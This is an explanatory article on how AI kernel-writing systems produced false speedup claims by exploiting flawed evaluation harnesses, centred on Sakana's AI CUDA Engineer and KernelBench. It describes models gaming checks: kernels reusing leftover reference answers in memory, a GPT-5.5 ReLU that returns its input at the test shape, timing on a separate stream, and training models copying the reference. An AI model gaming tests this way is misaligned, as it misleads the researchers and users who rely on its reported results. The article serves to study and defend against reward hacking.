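# Spurious performance claims from AI systems that exploit flawed evaluation code

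## How an automated claim of faster code is produced and checked

Some AI systems write programs and improve them by trial and error, using other programs to score each attempt. An error in the scoring program can give worthless output a high score, which the people running the system may then report as a breakthrough. Most of the documented cases concern code for graphics processors, where a language model rewrites a small numerical routine and an automatic test measures how many times faster the new version runs. The best-known case is the AI CUDA Engineer, which the Tokyo company Sakana AI announced in February 2025. *KForge* (2026), a paper on generating such routines for several makes of chip, reports that follow-up analysis found the system had exploited weaknesses in its evaluation code.

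### Kernels, PyTorch and CUDA

A graphics processor (GPU) carries out thousands of small calculations at once, which suits the matrix arithmetic inside neural networks. A kernel is a small program that runs one operation on a GPU, such as a matrix multiplication. Few AI researchers write kernels themselves. They write in PyTorch, a Python library that lets them multiply matrices in one line and passes the work to a ready-made kernel, often from a closed-source library made by the chip maker NVIDIA. Programmers who want a better kernel usually write it in CUDA, NVIDIA's extension of C and C++, which gives them direct control over the GPU's parallel threads and layers of memory.

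Much of the speedup comes from using slow memory less. A GPU has a little fast memory and a lot of slow memory. Suppose a network multiplies two matrices, scales the result and sets the negative numbers to zero. PyTorch in its ordinary mode runs a separate kernel for each step, and each kernel writes its result to slow memory for the next one to read back. A single "fused" kernel can do all three steps while the numbers are still in fast memory.

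Writing such kernels by hand takes a long time. According to *KernelBench* (Ouyang, Guo and colleagues, 2025), FlashAttention, a fast kernel for the central operation of the Transformer (the network design behind today's language models), appeared five years after the Transformer itself, and adapting it to NVIDIA's Hopper GPUs took until two years after the hardware's release. The delay costs money. In *Towards Automated Kernel Generation in the Era of LLMs*, Yu, Zang and colleagues (2026) judge that kernel quality often determines an AI system's throughput and cost more than the chip's peak speed does. METR, a research organisation that tests what AI systems can do, gives a rough estimate in *Measuring Automated Kernel Engineering* (2025) that optimized kernels save at least hundreds of millions of dollars a year worldwide. It also reports that human engineers are often paid thousands of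 dollars per kernel, whereas optimizing a PyTorch program with o3-mini, an OpenAI model from early 2025, saved more than it cost if the program would run for more than about 27 hours on one H100, a data-centre GPU.

### A minimal harness

Anyone who claims a faster kernel needs a reference implementation, a trusted version of the same operation, for comparison. They also need a harness, which is evaluation code that runs the new kernel (the candidate), checks its output, times it and returns a score.

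```
score(candidate, reference):
    repeat 5 times:
        x = random_inputs(fixed_shape)
        expected = reference(x)
        actual   = candidate(x)
        if actual differs from expected by more than 0.01:   # COMPARISON
            return 0
    t_candidate = average time of candidate(x), 100 runs     # CLOCK
    t_baseline  = average time of reference(x), 100 runs     # BASELINE
    return t_baseline / t_candidate
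```

The last line computes the speedup by dividing the baseline's time by the candidate's. If the baseline, the program the candidate has to beat, takes 2 milliseconds and the candidate takes 1, the speedup is 2x. Here the reference implementation is also the baseline, which is common but not necessary. The capitalised comments mark the places where the number can go wrong. A weak comparison lets through a candidate that computes the wrong thing. A faulty clock makes the candidate's measured time too short, and a slow baseline makes the time it is compared against too long.

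The harness cannot require a kernel's output to match the reference exactly, because GPU arithmetic rounds its results and adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits. Someone therefore has to choose a tolerance. The *KernelBench* announcement from Stanford's Scaling Intelligence Lab set it at 0.01, which it describes as generous, to leave room for lower precision and alternative algorithms. *The FM Agent* (2025), which presents a later kernel-writing system, cut it to 0.0001 to bring results closer to production requirements.

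The harness also cannot try every input. No general procedure can decide whether two programs agree on all inputs, because it would solve Turing's halting problem, so harnesses test a sample. Ouyang and colleagues checked 100 generated kernels and found that five random inputs gave the same verdicts as a hundred. This is good evidence about ordinary bugs but little evidence about candidates tailored to the kind of input the harness draws, because all hundred inputs came from the same source.

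*KernelBench-Verified* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports an example involving ReLU, an operation that replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves other numbers unchanged. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 wrote a kernel that checked whether the input had the shape used in the test and, if so, returned it unchanged. This gave the correct output because all the test inputs were between 0 and 1, and the harness reported a 374x speedup.

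The main processor hands work to the GPU and continues without waiting for it, so a timer that doesn't account for this measures only how long the handoff took. Ouyang and colleagues therefore record start and end times on the GPU, run each program three times to warm up, and average 100 timed runs. This method can still be fooled, because a GPU accepts work through several parallel queues, known as streams, and a candidate that computes on one stream while the timer measures another appears to finish almost at once. The release notes for Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1*, a revision of the benchmark, list this among the common patterns. They also describe a fault that can distort results without any trick. Dozens of the original tasks finished in microseconds on an H100, so the fixed time needed to start a kernel could make up most of the measured time. The lab enlarged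 the ReLU task, which increased its running time from 0.013 to 6.97 milliseconds.

PyTorch alone offers several baselines. Its ordinary mode, "Eager", runs operations one at a time, while `torch.compile` analyses the whole program beforehand and fuses the operations it can. When Ouyang and colleagues scored DeepSeek-R1's kernels for single operations, 12% beat Eager and 38% beat `torch.compile`, which has an overhead that shows on very short tasks. Numerical settings matter as much as the choice of mode. Recent NVIDIA GPUs can run matrix multiplications on faster circuits, the Tensor Cores, in a slightly less precise format called TF32. One line of PyTorch turns this on, but the original KernelBench baseline leaves it off. When Zhang and colleagues turned it on for the baseline, the average speedup of the same GPT-5.5 kernels on chains of operations fell from 1.67x to 0.88x.

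### KernelBench

Most of the evidence in this field comes from one benchmark, KernelBench, from Stanford and Princeton. It consists of 250 tasks, each a piece of PyTorch code with a function that generates inputs of a fixed shape. The language model has to return a replacement that computes the same thing faster, using any technique and any programming language. Level 1 has 100 single operations, such as a matrix multiplication or a convolution. Level 2 has 100 chains of operations that a programmer could fuse, such as a convolution followed by an added constant and a ReLU. Level 3 has 50 whole networks, including AlexNet and a small GPT. The Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab added 20 harder tasks as a fourth level but published no baseline results for them.

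For each Level 2 task, a script randomly picked one main operation and two to five follow-ups, and a language model wrote the PyTorch code. People cleaned up and checked all the tasks by hand but missed some weak ones. METR reviewed the first three levels and removed 45 tasks, including some that simplify to a constant. One example is the mean of a softmax. A softmax rescales a list of numbers so that they add up to 1, so their mean depends only on how many there are. A program can return that mean without reading the input.

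KernelBench summarises a model's performance with a measure that combines correctness and speed:

$$\text{fast}_p = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}(\text{correct}_i \wedge \text{speedup}_i > p)$$

fast_p is the share of the N tasks on which the kernel passes the comparison and has a speedup above p. Setting p to 0 gives the correctness rate, and setting it to 1 gives the share of tasks on which the model beat PyTorch. With one attempt per task, the best models of early 2025 beat PyTorch on fewer than 20% of tasks on average. Because fast_p only counts successes above a threshold, a 374x result counts the same as a 1.1x result with p set to 1. One extreme result can, however, inflate an average of speedups or a headline that reports only the largest one.

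Many groups adopted KernelBench because it needs no expert-written solutions and runs on whatever GPU a laboratory has. Its PyTorch code serves as both the reference for correct output and the baseline for speed. The Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab lists teams at Meta, Nvidia, METR, Sakana AI, Cognition AI and Prime Intellect among the groups that have worked with it, and the UK AI Security Institute offers a version in its public collection of evaluations. A flaw in the original harness could therefore affect many results.

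### Driving a model with the score

Developers can use a score that a computer produces in seconds, without human judgement, to rank models. They can also use it to guide a search with a finished model or to train the model further.

Search does not change the model. The system prompts the model for a candidate, runs the harness, keeps the best results, and includes some of them in the next prompt. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) describes this loop in Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve. A person supplies instructions, a starting program and an evaluator. The model proposes changes, and only the top-ranked correct programs return to the pool used for the next round. Lange, Prasad and colleagues (2025) used a similar evolutionary search in *The AI CUDA Engineer*. METR's agent made 300 attempts on a typical problem, running eight in parallel and starting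 each new one from an earlier attempt sampled according to speedup.

Extra attempts help a model beat PyTorch on more tasks, but each one is also another chance to hit a flaw in the harness. In experiments by Ouyang and colleagues, DeepSeek-V3 beat PyTorch on 4% of the Level 2 tasks with one sample per task and on 37% with a hundred. DeepSeek-R1 rose from 36% to 72% on the same level when it could see error messages and timing profiles over ten rounds.

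In reinforcement learning, the system generates many candidates, scores them, and adjusts the model's parameters so that high-scoring output becomes more likely. *Kevin* (Baronio, Marsella and colleagues, 2025) trained a 32-billion-parameter model this way on 180 KernelBench tasks. A wrong kernel received a reward of 0, and a correct one received 0.3 plus its speedup, with no upper limit. A correct kernel that only matched PyTorch's speed therefore received 1.3, and one that ran twice as fast received 2.3.

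The training procedure compares each candidate's reward with the average for its group of attempts at the same task, then reinforces whatever behavior produced the above-average ones. It uses no information about how a candidate got its score beyond what the harness checks.

The method raised the share of tasks with a correct kernel from 56% to 82% and the mean speedup from 0.53x to 1.10x. But Baronio and colleagues also found that models in training would copy the PyTorch reference into their answer instead of writing a kernel, so they added strict rules to reject such output. A smaller model that they tried first did the same and failed to learn the task.

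### Reward hacking, exploits and spurious gains

This behaviour is called reward hacking, which means getting a high score on a measure without doing the task it was meant to capture. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) gave the first formal definition. It distinguishes the true reward, which the designers care about, from a proxy reward, which the system optimizes, and calls a proxy unhackable if increasing its expected value can never decrease the expected true reward. Across all possible policies, including those that act partly at random, this condition holds only when one of the two rewards is constant and so carries no information. In kernel work, the true reward is a correct program that runs fast in real use, and the proxy is the harness's score. The theorem leaves little hope of a useful score that is unhackable by design, but it does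 not predict that a system will exploit any given harness.

*AI Finds A Way* (2026) divides reward hacking into two kinds, according to where the weakness lies. In the first, the scoring rule itself rewards the wrong thing, so the remedy is to change what earns the reward. Testing ReLU only on positive numbers seems to be an example. In the second, the rule is reasonable, but the environment has a bug that lets the system get around the task, and fixing the bug solves the problem. A timer that measures the wrong stream seems to belong here, though the boundary between the two kinds is unclear.

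For kernels, an exploit is a property of a candidate, intended or not, that raises its score through a flaw in the harness or the test data. A spurious gain is a reported improvement that disappears when someone measures the same output correctly. In the ReLU case, the exploit is the line that returns the input unchanged, and the spurious gain is the reported 374x speedup. Zhang and colleagues repeated the comparison with hidden tests, which use inputs the model did not have while producing candidates. One set was the original inputs multiplied by −1, which a kernel that returns its input unchanged cannot pass.

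Reward hacking does not always produce a spurious speedup. *Fine-Tuning GPT-5 for GPU Kernel Generation* (2026) lists six types of hack that appeared in training. In one, the model ran PyTorch's own operator and then passed the result through a custom kernel that only copied it. The output was correct, and measuring the speed again would give the same unremarkable result, but the model received the reward for correctness without writing the kernel it was supposed to write.

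A large speedup can be genuine. One KernelBench task multiplies a matrix by a diagonal matrix, which is zero everywhere except along its diagonal. PyTorch's reference code builds the full diagonal matrix and multiplies by all the zeros. Several models wrote kernels that scale each row directly, which is mathematically equivalent and takes much less work. Ouyang and colleagues measured a 13x speedup for one of these kernels.

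Spurious gains are easy to confuse with fraud, but fraud requires a person to report something they know is false. A research team can publish a spurious gain in good faith because its own test harness produced the number. Whether the model intended to cheat is less clear. *AI Finds A Way* notes that reward hacking often amounts to optimizing the objective exactly as specified, but a kernel that checks for the test's input shape and then skips the work is hard to see as an innocent mistake. The definition of an exploit leaves open whether the model intended it.

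Random measurement noise is another, much smaller source of false improvements. KernelBench timings vary by less than 3% from run to run, and METR counted only speedups above 2% to avoid crediting noise. Noise varies between repeated measurements, but an exploit gives the same inflated result every time on the same harness, so rerunning the original evaluation is a poor defence against exploits.

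If a model has seen the solution to a test task in its training data, the kernel it returns may be correct on every input and as fast as reported. A better harness would not change the measured speedup, but the score would still overstate how well the model does on new tasks. KernelBench came without expert solutions that could leak into training data, but it also didn't separate training tasks from test tasks. Baronio and colleagues therefore wrote 80 new tasks and evaluated their model on those and on 20 original tasks that they had kept out of training.

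## The AI CUDA Engineer: the hundredfold claim of February 2025 and its correction

Sakana AI's announcement claimed speedups "as high as 10—100x" over PyTorch (quoted in Import AI, 2025). The accompanying paper is dated 20 February 2025. By the end of the next day, users of X had reported that one of the most spectacular kernels was slower than PyTorch, and the company had apologized and promised to revise its results.

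### The four stages

Lange and colleagues ran the system on all 250 tasks in the original KernelBench. KernelBench defines each task as a PyTorch object that stores its own weights. In the first stage, a language model rewrites this object as a plain function that takes the weights as inputs, and the system checks the function against the original on random inputs. The system includes this stage because the models had difficulty translating the original objects directly, not because it makes the code faster.

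In the second stage, a model translates the function into a CUDA kernel. The system compiles and runs the kernel, then compares its output with PyTorch's. If the kernel doesn't compile or its output is wrong, another model call summarizes the error and the first model tries again, up to ten times. Together, the models Lange and colleagues tried produced passing kernels for 229 of the 250 tasks.

The third stage is an evolutionary search that starts from the translated kernel. The system requests four new kernels in each of ten rounds, or 40 per task. A prompt can include up to five earlier kernels that passed the comparison, ordered from slowest to fastest so that the model can infer what made the later ones faster. It can also include profiling data, which show where a kernel spends its time. The system uses four models (o3-mini, DeepSeek-R1, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o) because a mixture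 did better than a single model in most tests. Some prompts include instructions to combine kernels that take different approaches.

In the fourth stage, the system stores its kernels in an archive and looks up those for similar operations when it starts a new task. These examples helped it translate 6 of 15 tasks it had previously failed to translate. Lange and colleagues put the cost at about $15 in model fees per kernel and the running time at less than two hours.

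The whole system relies on the comparison with PyTorch to catch incorrect kernels. The search ranks the kernels that pass by speed, and the system uses the fastest as examples for generating more. No later step removes a kernel that passes without doing the computation, and its speed makes it look like the best example available.

### What Sakana claimed

The 10 to 100x speedups in the announcement were the extremes. In the paper, Lange and colleagues report that the system's best kernel was at least as fast as PyTorch's ordinary mode on 186 of the 250 tasks, with a median speedup of 1.52x on those 186. The median over all 250 tasks, including the 64 on which the system did worse than PyTorch or failed, was 1.34x. The system produced 149 kernels that were at least as fast as `torch.compile`.

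The gains on whole networks were smaller still. On Level 3 of KernelBench, 30 of the 50 networks ran at least as fast as PyTorch, and the median speedup among them was 1.42x. The paper's worked example is ResNet-18, an image classifier, which the search made up to 1.44x faster, partly by fusing an addition with the ReLU that follows it. Fusion is an ordinary kernel optimization, and the result is plausible.

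The large numbers came from single operations and short chains of them. Lange and colleagues report speedups of at least 50x for multiplication by a diagonal matrix and for some fused 3D convolutions. Press coverage overstated the scope of these results. TechCrunch's *Sakana walks back claims that its AI can dramatically speed up model training* (2025) describes a system that could speed up the training of certain models by up to 100x. The paper covers only the forward pass, in which a network computes its output. Training also needs a backward pass, which computes how to change the weights, and Lange and colleagues had left that for future work. Even in the forward pass, speeding up one operation by 100x does not speed up the rest of the network.

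Sakana also released the archive, which it advertised as more than 17,000 "verified" kernels. The paper's summary lists 30,615 kernels, of which 17,481 are correct. The breakdown gives 3,271 correct kernels for Level 3, but the two categories of error for that level also add up to 3,271, so someone probably swapped the correct and incorrect counts. In that case, the number of correct kernels would be 16,459. This small difference matters far less than the meaning of "verified", which was that a kernel had passed Sakana's own harness.

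### The outside tests

Because Sakana had published its kernels, anyone with a suitable GPU could run them. An X user with the handle @main_horse tested a kernel with a reported speedup of 150x and found that it ran about three times slower than PyTorch. The same user also found that the kernel's output matched PyTorch's when the kernel ran second but was wrong when it ran first.

A correct kernel should give the same answer whichever program runs before it. This kernel's answer depended on the order, which suggested that it was reusing PyTorch's result instead of computing its own.

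Lucas Beyer, then a researcher at OpenAI, looked at the same code and concluded that it contained a subtle error. According to TechCrunch, he also wrote that Sakana had run its benchmark twice and got "wildly different results", which "should make them stop and think". Noise changes KernelBench timings by less than 3%, so a large difference between two runs means that something else has changed.

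The kernel could both skip its work and be three times slower than PyTorch if it contained code for the full calculation but failed to carry it out in Sakana's test. The slowdown would then be its speed when it does the work, since an empty kernel can't be slower than a matrix multiplication. An ordinary bug can cause this failure, for example if the program starts the kernel on too few threads or with the wrong dimensions.

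### How the kernel passed without computing the answer

The fault comes from the way PyTorch manages GPU memory. Requesting memory from the GPU's driver is slow, so PyTorch keeps blocks that a program has finished with and reuses them for later requests. Freeing a block marks it as available but does not erase the numbers in it. *Why record_stream Matters*, a post about a memory bug in the SGLang software for running language models, includes a short program that deletes an array, creates another of the same type and length, and checks that the new array has the same memory address.

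A kernel also needs memory for its output. Programmers usually request uninitialized memory, which still contains whatever was last written there. Not clearing it first saves time and is safe as long as the kernel overwrites the whole block.

Suppose the task is to double four numbers, and the test input is 3, 1, 4, 2. The harness runs the reference implementation first:

```
STEP                                        BLOCK A IN GPU MEMORY
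1. The reference writes its answer          6  2  8  4
2. The harness saves a copy elsewhere       6  2  8  4
3. PyTorch frees block A                    6  2  8  4   (free, not erased)
4. The candidate requests room for
   four numbers and receives block A        6  2  8  4   (now its output)
5. The candidate computes nothing           6  2  8  4
6. The harness compares the output
   with its saved copy                      6  2  8  4   -> "correct"
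```

If the candidate runs first, it requests a block and receives different leftover values, perhaps 0, 0, 0, 0 or the remains of an earlier calculation. It again computes nothing and returns them. The reference then produces 6, 2, 8, 4, the comparison fails, and the candidate scores zero. The reversed order works as a test because the answer isn't yet in memory when the candidate requests its block. Overwriting the freed block with nonsense values between steps 3 and 4 would have the same effect.

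The harness must keep one copy of the right answer for the comparison, so the fault occurs only if freed memory holds a second copy. In the example, the second copy exists because the harness saved the answer elsewhere. The reference itself can also create one. For instance, a reference might multiply two lower triangular matrices, which have only zeros above the diagonal, and then set everything above the diagonal of the product to zero. The product already has zeros there, so this last step only makes a duplicate. PyTorch returns the duplicate and frees the original, which contains the complete answer.

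The usual ways of making a correctness test stricter don't help here. Testing a hundred random inputs instead of five doesn't work because the reference runs before the candidate each time and leaves a fresh answer in memory. A tighter tolerance doesn't help either, because the candidate's output matches the reference to the last digit. That exact match is itself a little suspicious, since two kernels that add numbers in different orders usually give slightly different results because of rounding.

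The fault also explains why the false speedups can be so large. A kernel that does nothing takes only as long as the GPU needs to start and finish it, so its reported speedup depends on how much work it skipped. If the empty kernel takes 0.01 milliseconds and the reference takes 1.5 milliseconds, the harness reports a 150x speedup. On a task where the reference took ten times as long, it would report 1,500x for the same kernel.

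### METR had found the same fault

METR described this fault on 14 February 2025, six days before the date on Sakana's paper. It had been testing language models on KernelBench with its own agent, and one of the results was "way too fast". METR found that the kernel was reusing memory that held the reference's answer, and removed the result before publishing its averages.

Both groups therefore had the same kind of kernel in their results from the same benchmark. METR took an implausible speed as a reason to look at the code, while Sakana published its implausible speeds as findings. According to the amended paper, Sakana's researchers "sanity-check" their top kernels for accuracy on a range of inputs and for trivial code. If they did this before publication, the check missed the 150x kernel. For the reason given above, testing on a range of inputs can't catch the memory fault unless the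 tester also changes the order of the programs.

Sakana can't be blamed much for missing a report that was less than a week old, since its experiments were probably finished by then. But the amended paper cites METR's report twice, once for having removed weak tasks from KernelBench and once to complain that METR reports average speedups, which Lange and colleagues think makes its robustness hard to assess. They do not mention that METR had already described the memory fault. They credit @main_horse with finding it, and he or she does seem to have discovered it independently in Sakana's kernels.

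### Sakana's correction

Sakana published a statement on 21 February. It wrote that a "memory exploit" in its test code had let the system skip the correctness check "in a number of cases", as Hackster reports in *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025). It also said the system could find "other novel exploits" in the benchmark's tasks. The company said it had strengthened its harness and would revise the paper, and it apologized to readers for the oversight.

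The amended paper has a softer version of the same sentence, with "in a small percentage of cases" in place of the statement's "in a number of cases". Lange and colleagues thank @main_horse for the help and report that they have made the harness more robust.

The two phrases can both be true, and neither comes with a count. A small percentage could still be a lot of kernels, since one percent of the 17,481 that Sakana listed as correct would be about 175. Even a few false results can undermine a headline about the largest speedups, because it depends on a handful of kernels, and an exploit that removes nearly all of the running time puts a kernel among the fastest. If one kernel in a hundred had a false speedup, the median of 1.52x would hardly change, but every result above 50x might be false.

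The summary of the amended paper still includes the median speedup of 1.52x, the 186 successful tasks and the speedups of at least 50x. The limitations section does not state whether Lange and colleagues remeasured these results after repairing the harness. The large numbers are on the first page, but the warning about the memory exploit is on page 22.

Sakana's chief executive, David Ha, told Nikkei Asia that preliminary results suggested the improvement would be "closer to the 10% to 100% level", according to Techmeme's summary, *Sakana CEO David Ha says its AI CUDA Engineer "cheated"*. A 100% improvement is a 2x speedup, so Ha had cut the claim from 10–100x to 1.1–2x.

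### The September paper

Seven months later, Sakana researchers argued in *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (Lange, Sun et al., 2025) that KernelBench itself makes artificial speedups easy to get. A new version of their system achieved an average speedup of 3.13x on the 200 tasks of Levels 1 and 2, which fell to 1.49x when they excluded the tasks they judged to be contaminated.

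The September figures come from a new system, not a recount of the February results. It used newer models, among them o3, o4-mini, GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 3.7. It requested eight kernels in each round instead of four, and used language models to screen them before running the four most promising on a GPU. The February paper also reported medians, while the September comparison uses averages, which a single very large value can raise. The fall from 3.13x to 1.49x therefore shows how much weak tasks can add to the average of a similar system from the same laboratory, but not how much of the February result was false.

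Lange and colleagues excluded a task for any of five reasons. Four are numerical properties of the reference's output: all its values lie between −0.01 and 0.01, it varies too little between random seeds, it is too uniform along one of its dimensions, or it barely changes when the input does. A kernel can pass such a task with an approximate or constant answer. METR's earlier filtering of the benchmark inspired these rules. The fifth reason is that the reference is inefficient or includes redundant steps, which they used Claude Sonnet 3.7 to check.

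Their lists contain 88 of the 200 tasks, 19 from Level 1 and 69 from Level 2. If both averages are simple means over tasks, the 88 excluded tasks must have averaged a little over 5x. Most were excluded only for the fifth reason, the language model's opinion of the reference. That criterion is broad for Level 2, where every task is meant to leave room for fusing steps. The excluded group probably contains some good kernels as well as false ones, so the difference between 3.13x and 1.49x does not measure the share that came from cheating.

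The paper's appendix prints the code of two kernels whose speedups it describes as fake. One multiplies by a diagonal matrix and achieves a 51x speedup over PyTorch. Its output is correct, and it is faster because it skips the multiplications by zero. Ouyang and colleagues had measured a 13x speedup from the same shortcut. The 51x figure mostly reflects a badly written reference implementation.

The second kernel reaches a 124x speedup on a chain of operations that averages the data down to a single value at each position and ends with a softmax, a tanh and a multiplication by a constant. Since the outputs of a softmax add up to 1, the softmax of a single value is always 1, and nothing before it affects the result. The kernel fills its output with the resulting constant, and a comment in its code explains that a softmax of a single value is "always 1.0".

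These two results alone would contribute about 0.87 to an average over 200 tasks, more than a quarter of the 3.13x. Neither of them involves the memory fault. This matters for the February claims, because the same tasks appear there. The February paper highlights three results above 50x, and all three are on tasks that the September paper excludes:

| KernelBench task | Speedup in the February paper | Why the September paper excludes the task |
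|---|---|---|
| Multiplication by a diagonal matrix | 57x | Inefficient reference |
| 3D convolution, group normalization, mean | 85x | Output hardly varies, even with new inputs |
| Transposed 3D convolution, mean, addition, softmax, tanh, scaling | 84x | Output hardly varies, even with new inputs; inefficient reference |

The table shows that Sakana's own later work does not support the most impressive numbers in the amended paper, though it doesn't prove that the February kernels used the same shortcuts as the September ones. Repairing the memory fault would not have removed those numbers, because a kernel that returns the right constant passes a valid comparison in any order.

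To replace KernelBench, Lange and colleagues built a benchmark called robust-kbench. Its tasks come from common networks, such as a small handwritten-digit classifier, ResNet-18 and the Llama language model, and many include the backward pass. The harness can test each kernel with several sets of starting weights and several input shapes, whereas KernelBench uses one fixed shape. It also estimates running time in more than one way. During the search, they required each kernel's output to match PyTorch's to within 0.00001, a thousand times stricter than KernelBench's original tolerance.

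On these tasks the best speedup for a forward pass was about 2.5x, with smaller gains for backward passes. The search measured speed on a single input shape. When Lange and colleagues timed the finished kernels on other shapes, the ones for layer normalization and a simple linear layer lost some of their advantage, while the kernel for a ResNet block kept its speed. A developer who always runs the same shape could still use the first two, but their measured speedups don't apply to every shape.

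The 2.5x maximum is close to the range that Ha had predicted in the interview, and much nearer to the February medians than to the February headline claim. The address of the original announcement now leads to Sakana AI's *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization*, a page with the abstract of the September paper. Readers who follow old links from the February 2025 news coverage will therefore find a description of a different system and benchmark.

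### Did the system cheat?

Sakana explained that its system had cheated. The amended paper puts the word in quotation marks, Ha used it in his interview, and Import AI repeated the account under the heading of reward hacking. Import AI attributes the sentence about a "memory exploit" to the Twitter user who had tested the kernels, but the sentence matches Sakana's own statement almost word for word, so this description of the failure seems to have come from the company.

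Nobody at Sakana wrote the false kernels or meant to publish them. The search kept them because a flaw in the evaluation harness gave them high scores, which fits the usual definition of reward hacking. The company admitted the problem within about a day and named the person who had found it.

The phrase "the system had found a memory exploit" suggests a discovery, but an ordinary bug could also explain the kernel's behaviour. Requesting uninitialized memory is normal. Both kernels that Lange and colleagues print in their September appendix compute into such memory, and neither has anything to do with the memory fault. A model could write such a line and then, by mistake, produce a kernel that never fills in its output. Sakana's harness scored such a kernel as a record. The memory fault looks the same whether or not the model planned it, so showing intent would require the model's reasoning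 or a comment in the code, as with the kernel that returns a constant.

Sakana also wrote that such a system can "trick the verification sandbox". A sandbox is an isolated environment that limits what a program can access. Here the candidate ran after the reference and took its memory from the same pool, so it received the old answer through PyTorch's normal memory reuse, without having to get past any barrier.

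Beyer held the researchers responsible. They had built the test, and they had two sets of timings that disagreed. Their speedups were also so large that anyone in the field should have been suspicious, since NVIDIA's engineers have tuned the libraries behind PyTorch for years. Lange and colleagues found matrix multiplication hard to improve for this reason. An outsider quickly settled the question by running the two programs in the opposite order.

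The faulty harness seems to better explain why the claim was published. A language model will often write a kernel that doesn't work, and the harness exists to reject it. When the harness fails to do so, calling the result cheating shifts attention from the harness, which the researchers controlled, to the model's output, which they didn't. It also implies that the remedy is a better-behaved model, but if the test is broken, even an honest model will eventually produce false records if it makes enough mistakes.

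Sakana's system made about 30,000 kernels and promoted the fastest, so even a rare fault in the harness was likely to affect its best results. The critics overlook this when they treat the episode as carelessness with a single bad number. A careful engineer who tested one handwritten kernel on the same harness would probably never have met the fault. The researchers needed a stricter test than a human programmer would, and they had to look for the warning signs that Beyer listed.

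The outside tests showed that the claimed 150x speedup was false and that the harness could pass kernels that computed nothing. They don't establish TechCrunch's broader claim that "the system didn't work", because they didn't cover the many kernels with speedups between 1x and 2x, such as the one for ResNet-18. Those kernels may well be correct, but only Sakana measured them.

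## Wrong answers that pass the correctness check

In Sakana's case, a kernel could pass because the harness had left the right answer in memory. If the tests are too easy, a wrong kernel can also pass when the harness leaks nothing and compares the kernel's output with a correct reference.

A candidate belongs to this class if its output is within the tolerance on every input the harness tries, but it doesn't implement the operation. Its output may be wrong only on other valid inputs, or it may be wrong on the tested inputs by more than rounding can explain but less than the tolerance allows. The class includes ordinary bugs as well as shortcuts. It excludes kernels that return a saved copy of an earlier correct result, because their output is right and the timing is wrong.

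### A ReLU that returns its input

KernelBench's ReLU task supplies a table of 4,096 by 393,216 numbers, about 1.6 billion in all, and draws each one at random between 0 and 1. The prompt includes the function that generates them, so the model has the exact shape and range of the test data before it writes anything. The kernel that GPT-5.5 wrote for Zhang and colleagues worked like this:

```
if the input has 4096 rows and 393216 columns:
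    return the input                  # no computation
else:
    return working_relu_kernel(input)
```

At the test shape, it gives these results:

| Input | Correct ReLU | GPT-5.5's output | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0 |
| −0.7 | 0 | −0.7 | 0.7 |

The harness only tests inputs like the one in the first row, so more trials or a tighter tolerance wouldn't catch the error. A real ReLU has to read 1.6 billion numbers from slow memory and write 1.6 billion back. The shortcut skips both steps, which is how it reached a 374x speedup, the largest in the evaluation.

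Testing other shapes would not have exposed it either, since the second branch contains a working kernel. Zhang and colleagues take that branch as a sign of deliberate reward hacking, but a fallback for unexpected shapes is also normal in specialised GPU code, so the branch alone proves little. Even the line that returns the input can be defended on a literal reading, because Ouyang and colleagues write that a task's input function specifies the exact inputs the kernel has to handle, and the kernel is right on those inputs. But the task asked for a ReLU, which would be unnecessary if the data were never negative.

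Ouyang and colleagues had defended random testing partly by arguing that AI kernels have simple control flow, meaning few branches that could behave differently on untested inputs. This is a fair description of most honest kernels, but GPT-5.5's program has a branch that applies only to the test.

Honest mistakes can pass for the same reason. In another task, GPT-5.5 computed a variance with a well-known shortcut, subtracting the square of the average from the average of the squares. When the two are nearly equal, the subtraction loses most of the accurate digits. The error stayed below 0.0001 on the standard inputs, but it rose to 0.236 when Zhang and colleagues tripled the inputs and to 0.089 when they divided them by 100.

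Testing at one fixed shape also misses other errors. A GPU kernel usually splits its input into blocks, and the last block may be only partly full. According to *The Correctness Illusion in LLM-Generated GPU Kernels* (2026), kernels that mishandle a partly full block pass at the benchmark's shape and fail at others. Rows of 393,216 numbers divide evenly into blocks of 1,024, so with that block size the code for a partly full block never runs.

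Zhang and colleagues nevertheless kept the shapes fixed in their hidden tests. Fast GPU code depends on knowing sizes in advance, and one kernel in their study reached a 2.2x speedup partly because it contained a loop written for exactly 64 channels. Their choice is reasonable, since testing at other sizes would penalise ordinary specialisation. But a specialised kernel should still reject sizes it can't handle, because silently returning a wrong answer is dangerous even if the benchmark allows it.

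Wrong kernels that pass the correctness check are common. Zhang and colleagues tested seven models, and on 35 of the 250 tasks at least one model wrote a kernel that passed the standard check but failed a hidden one. *A Contract-Grade Verifier for LLM-Generated GPU Kernels* (2026) reports a much higher rate with a stricter verifier. Of 2,638 kernels, 1,487 passed KernelBench's original check but failed the new one, while 14 failed the original and passed the new one. Neither count separates shortcuts from bugs, and the second depends on how far the verifier's requirements go beyond the original task.

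### Outputs smaller than the tolerance

KernelBench compares outputs with a standard PyTorch function. In the form given by Shi (2026), in *Beyond atol and rtol*, a number passes if

$$|o - r| \le \text{atol} + \text{rtol}\cdot|r|$$

where *o* is the candidate's output and *r* the reference's. The first allowance, atol, is a fixed amount, and rtol is a fraction of the right answer. KernelBench originally set both to 0.01.

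Suppose the right answer is 0.005. The total tolerance is 0.01 + 0.01 × 0.005, or 0.01005. A kernel that returns 0 is off by 0.005 and passes. A kernel that returns −0.005 has the wrong sign, and one that returns 0.015 gives three times the right answer, but both are off by 0.01 and also pass. If the right answer were 50, the tolerance would be 0.51, or about 1%, which is much more reasonable. The fixed part of the tolerance causes the problem because it stays the same however small the answers get.

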